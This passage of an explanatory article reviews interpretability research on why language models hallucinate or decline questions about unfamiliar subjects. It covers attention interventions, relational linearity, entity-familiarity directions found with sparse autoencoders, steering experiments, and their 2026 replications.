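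Finally, they intervened on attention, the part of each layer that moves information between words. They took 1,000 prompts on which the irrelevant sentence had determined Llama's answer and blocked attention to that sentence at layers 17 and 24. The average probability of the answer suggested by the sentence fell from 25.5% to 13.1%, and 465 of the 1,000 answers changed to one based on the question. Blocking it at two random layers lowered the probability by only 4.5 points. When they blocked attention to the question instead, 225 of 1,000 answers flipped towards the irrelevant sentence. They blocked attention across whole layers and left individual attention heads for later work.

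This is good evidence that models can work out what kind of answer they need before they choose one. But here the model classifies the answer, for example as a language, while the snake example requires it to classify the subject. Honda and a French film aren't similar, so similarity between subjects can't explain "Japanese".

Such a candidate came first in about 24% of prompts for Llama 3 70B and 25% for the 8B model, so larger size did not help much. The study also used only base models, which have no training in declining to answer, and nobody would normally mention Honda before asking about a film. It didn't separate questions whose answers the model had learned from the rest. When the unrelated sentence displaced a correct answer, something in the prompt may have overridden a learned fact, whereas in knowledge overshadowing a common pattern does so. The experiment doesn't test what a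 model does when it hasn't learned the fact and the prompt contains no distraction.

### Questions with a ready-made answer

In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models guess more often when a simple rule connects subjects to answers. They asked four chat models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, 200 questions for each of 15 relations, such as a company's chief executive or a landmark's country. The subjects were all invented, so the only right response was to decline to answer.

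They represented a real subject and its answer as lists of numbers, *s* and *o*, taken from the model's activations. For each relation, they looked for one rule that would predict the answer from the subject:

predicted *o* = *Ws* + *b*

They then measured how much closer the prediction was to the correct answer than the subject itself had been:

Δcos = average of [cos(predicted *o*, *o*) − cos(*s*, *o*)]

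The cosine is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. A high Δcos means one rule works well for many subjects. Δcos was 0.94 for the country of a landmark and 0.62 for the chief executive of a company.

In all four models, the higher a relation's score, the more often the model answered questions about nonexistent subjects instead of declining, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.84. For example, one model placed the nonexistent Tedoso Hall in the United States. When models gave wrong answers about real subjects, the answers were more likely to be real things of the right kind, such as an existing company, if the score was high, and were more often made-up names if it was low.

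The rule is also a plausible mechanism for the snake error. In the toy corpus, nearby vectors led to nearly the same continuation. Likewise, if *s* for an unfamiliar skink is close to *s* for a lizard, the rule will predict nearly the same answer for both. Lu and colleagues also found that when models did answer, they were more accurate on relations with high scores, so the same structure may help a model when it has learned the fact and mislead it when it hasn't.

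However, they did not use the rule to predict which wrong answer a model would give about a particular invented subject, which is the evidence most needed to support the pattern-completion account. The evidence is only a correlation across 15 relations. A country is also easier to guess than an executive's name, whatever the model's internal structure, because there are far fewer countries than possible names. The correlation remained after statistical controls for this, but the researchers say they could not fully separate the two explanations.

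### Familiar names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked inside models for a signal that could control whether a model gives a ready-made answer or declines. They asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest.

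They then used sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into a few directions from a large dictionary, in the hope that each direction has one meaning. They scored each direction by how much more often it was active on known names than on unknown ones, or the reverse, and kept those that worked for all four types. One direction was active on "Michael Jordan", and another was active on both "Michael Joordan" and *20 Angry Men*. The best directions were in the middle layers, and they found similar ones in Llama 3.1 8B.

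To test whether such a direction affects behaviour, they added a multiple of it to the activations, a technique called steering:

new activations = old activations + α × direction

Strengthening the unknown-name direction made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B decline almost all of 100 questions about unknown names. It could also make the model decline a question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the known-name direction had a smaller average effect, but in one example it made the model invent facts about a nonexistent player it had previously declined to discuss. The dictionary of directions came from the base model, which suggests that post-training taught the chat model to decline by using a signal the base model already had.

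The signal may also affect recall. Some attention heads carry facts from a name to the end of the question. These heads attended more to known names than to unknown ones, and steering towards "unknown" reduced that attention.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model was simply continuing text, it completed a sentence about Michael Batkin's sport with "pickleball". When it was asked the same question as an assistant, it replied that it couldn't find a record of him. The researchers found a group of features, directions like those in Gemma, that promote this kind of refusal and appear to be active by default whenever the model acts as an assistant. For Michael Jordan, features associated with known names and answers suppressed these refusal features. When the researchers artificially activated the known-answer features for Batkin, the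 model named a seemingly random sport.

Kang's results offer a plausible reason for this kind of default. If post-training pairs unfamiliar questions with refusals, refusal becomes the model's default answer.

These signals are partial evidence that a model distinguishes inferred answers from remembered ones. Zucchet's model was less confident about people absent from its training text than about people in it. In an older Gemma chat model, Ferrando and colleagues found another direction that was more active before wrong answers than before right ones. Given one wrong answer and one right answer, its activity would identify the wrong one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This difference is far from reliable, and a user sees it only if it changes what the model writes.

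### Repeating the experiments in 2026

Strong steering shows that changing a model's activations can make it decline, but not that this is why it normally declines, since the added amount may be far outside the usual range. In the Gemma experiments, the added amount was about twice the size of the activations.

*Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) retested the published directions in Gemma 2 2B. The directions still distinguished known from unknown names, and under strong steering the model still declined more questions about unknown names, 79% instead of 33%. But setting the unknown-name direction to a high value within its natural range raised the refusal rate by only 1.5 percentage points, which could have been chance.

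They also paired similar questions, one about a known name and one about an unknown name, and copied a direction's natural value from the unknown name to the known one. If the direction normally controlled whether the model answered, the model should have started to decline. Copying the unknown-name direction reproduced 12% of the usual difference in how often the model declined, and copying the known-name direction reproduced 5%. Neither effect was clearly different from zero.

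Another test used two names for the same thing, such as the game *Battlefield Play4Free* and its abbreviation, BFP4F. The model was right 11.2 percentage points more often when the question used the common name, so it had learned some facts that it could not retrieve from the rare one. Copying all the activations at the end of the common name into the question that used the rare name recovered almost all of the gain, but copying only the published known-name direction recovered none of it.

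The broader idea of a familiarity signal did better than the single directions. Che and Li subtracted the average activations for known names from the average for unknown names and tested the resulting direction in the same way.

| Model | Effect of making a known name look unknown | Effect of making an unknown name look known |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89% | 7% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 27% | 61% |

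The percentages are shares of the normal difference in how often the model declined. In Llama, apparent unfamiliarity was nearly enough to cause a refusal, but apparent familiarity hardly removed one. The second effect was larger in Gemma. If models refuse by default and familiarity switches the refusal off, the effect in the second column should be large, so Gemma fits that description better than Llama. The models may carry the same information in several places, in which case changing it in only one place would understate the information's importance.

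Other replications are similarly mixed. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering a Polish model could suppress refusals as easily as produce them. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026), a direction in a model's activations clearly separated invented places such as Norlandia from real ones, but it made words of refusal less likely, and removing it barely changed the model's predictions. Che and Li also cite a replication on a Qwen model in which steering a single feature did not improve calibration. Models' activations do seem to reflect whether a name is familiar, but no single direction has been shown to control refusal in general.

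### A familiar subject with a missing fact

The Anthropic researchers also examined an error closer to the snake example than the one about Michael Batkin and pickleball. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude 3.5 Haiku named a famous paper on image recognition that Karpathy did not write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, it declined to answer. Several of the known-name and known-answer features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model also declined to answer the question about Karpathy.

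In their explanation, the model recognised the name without having learned the answer. This weakened the default refusal, and the model then named a paper that suited someone in Karpathy's field. This is one example, and the researchers needed strong interventions to change the outcome, so the doubts about steering also apply here. Activating the unknown-name features was also not enough to make the model decline the question about Michael Jordan. Still, the explanation fits how Ferrando's team defined a known name. A model that gets two facts about a film right may not have learned who directed it, and a signal for the film's name can't be used to tell which facts are missing.

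Snakes are a very familiar subject, so if a model had somehow learned a great deal about them but not whether they have legs, that familiarity could suppress a refusal. The model would then follow the pattern for similar animals and answer that snakes have legs. The simple account attributes such an error to a missing fact. For an assistant, the account must now add that the subject seems familiar enough for the model to answer.

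This changes where one should expect the most errors. Suppose that an assistant has learned whether an animal has legs in 5% of cases for very obscure legless species, 50% for moderately known ones and 99% for famous ones. Suppose also that when it hasn't learned the fact, it answers 10%, 80% and 99% of the time respectively, and always answers "legs". Multiplying the share of unlearned facts by the share of answers gives these error rates:

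| Legless species | Without declining | With declining |
|---|---|---|
| Very obscure | 95% | 9.5% |
| Moderately known | 50% | 40% |
| Famous | 1% | about 1% |

The numbers are invented, but the reasoning holds for any assistant that declines to answer mainly when a name is unfamiliar. Such an assistant should do worst on species that are familiar from training but that it hasn't learned either have or lack legs, rather than on the most obscure species, as a base model should. An experimenter who tested the assistant on only the rarest names could find few errors and wrongly conclude that it had no category default.
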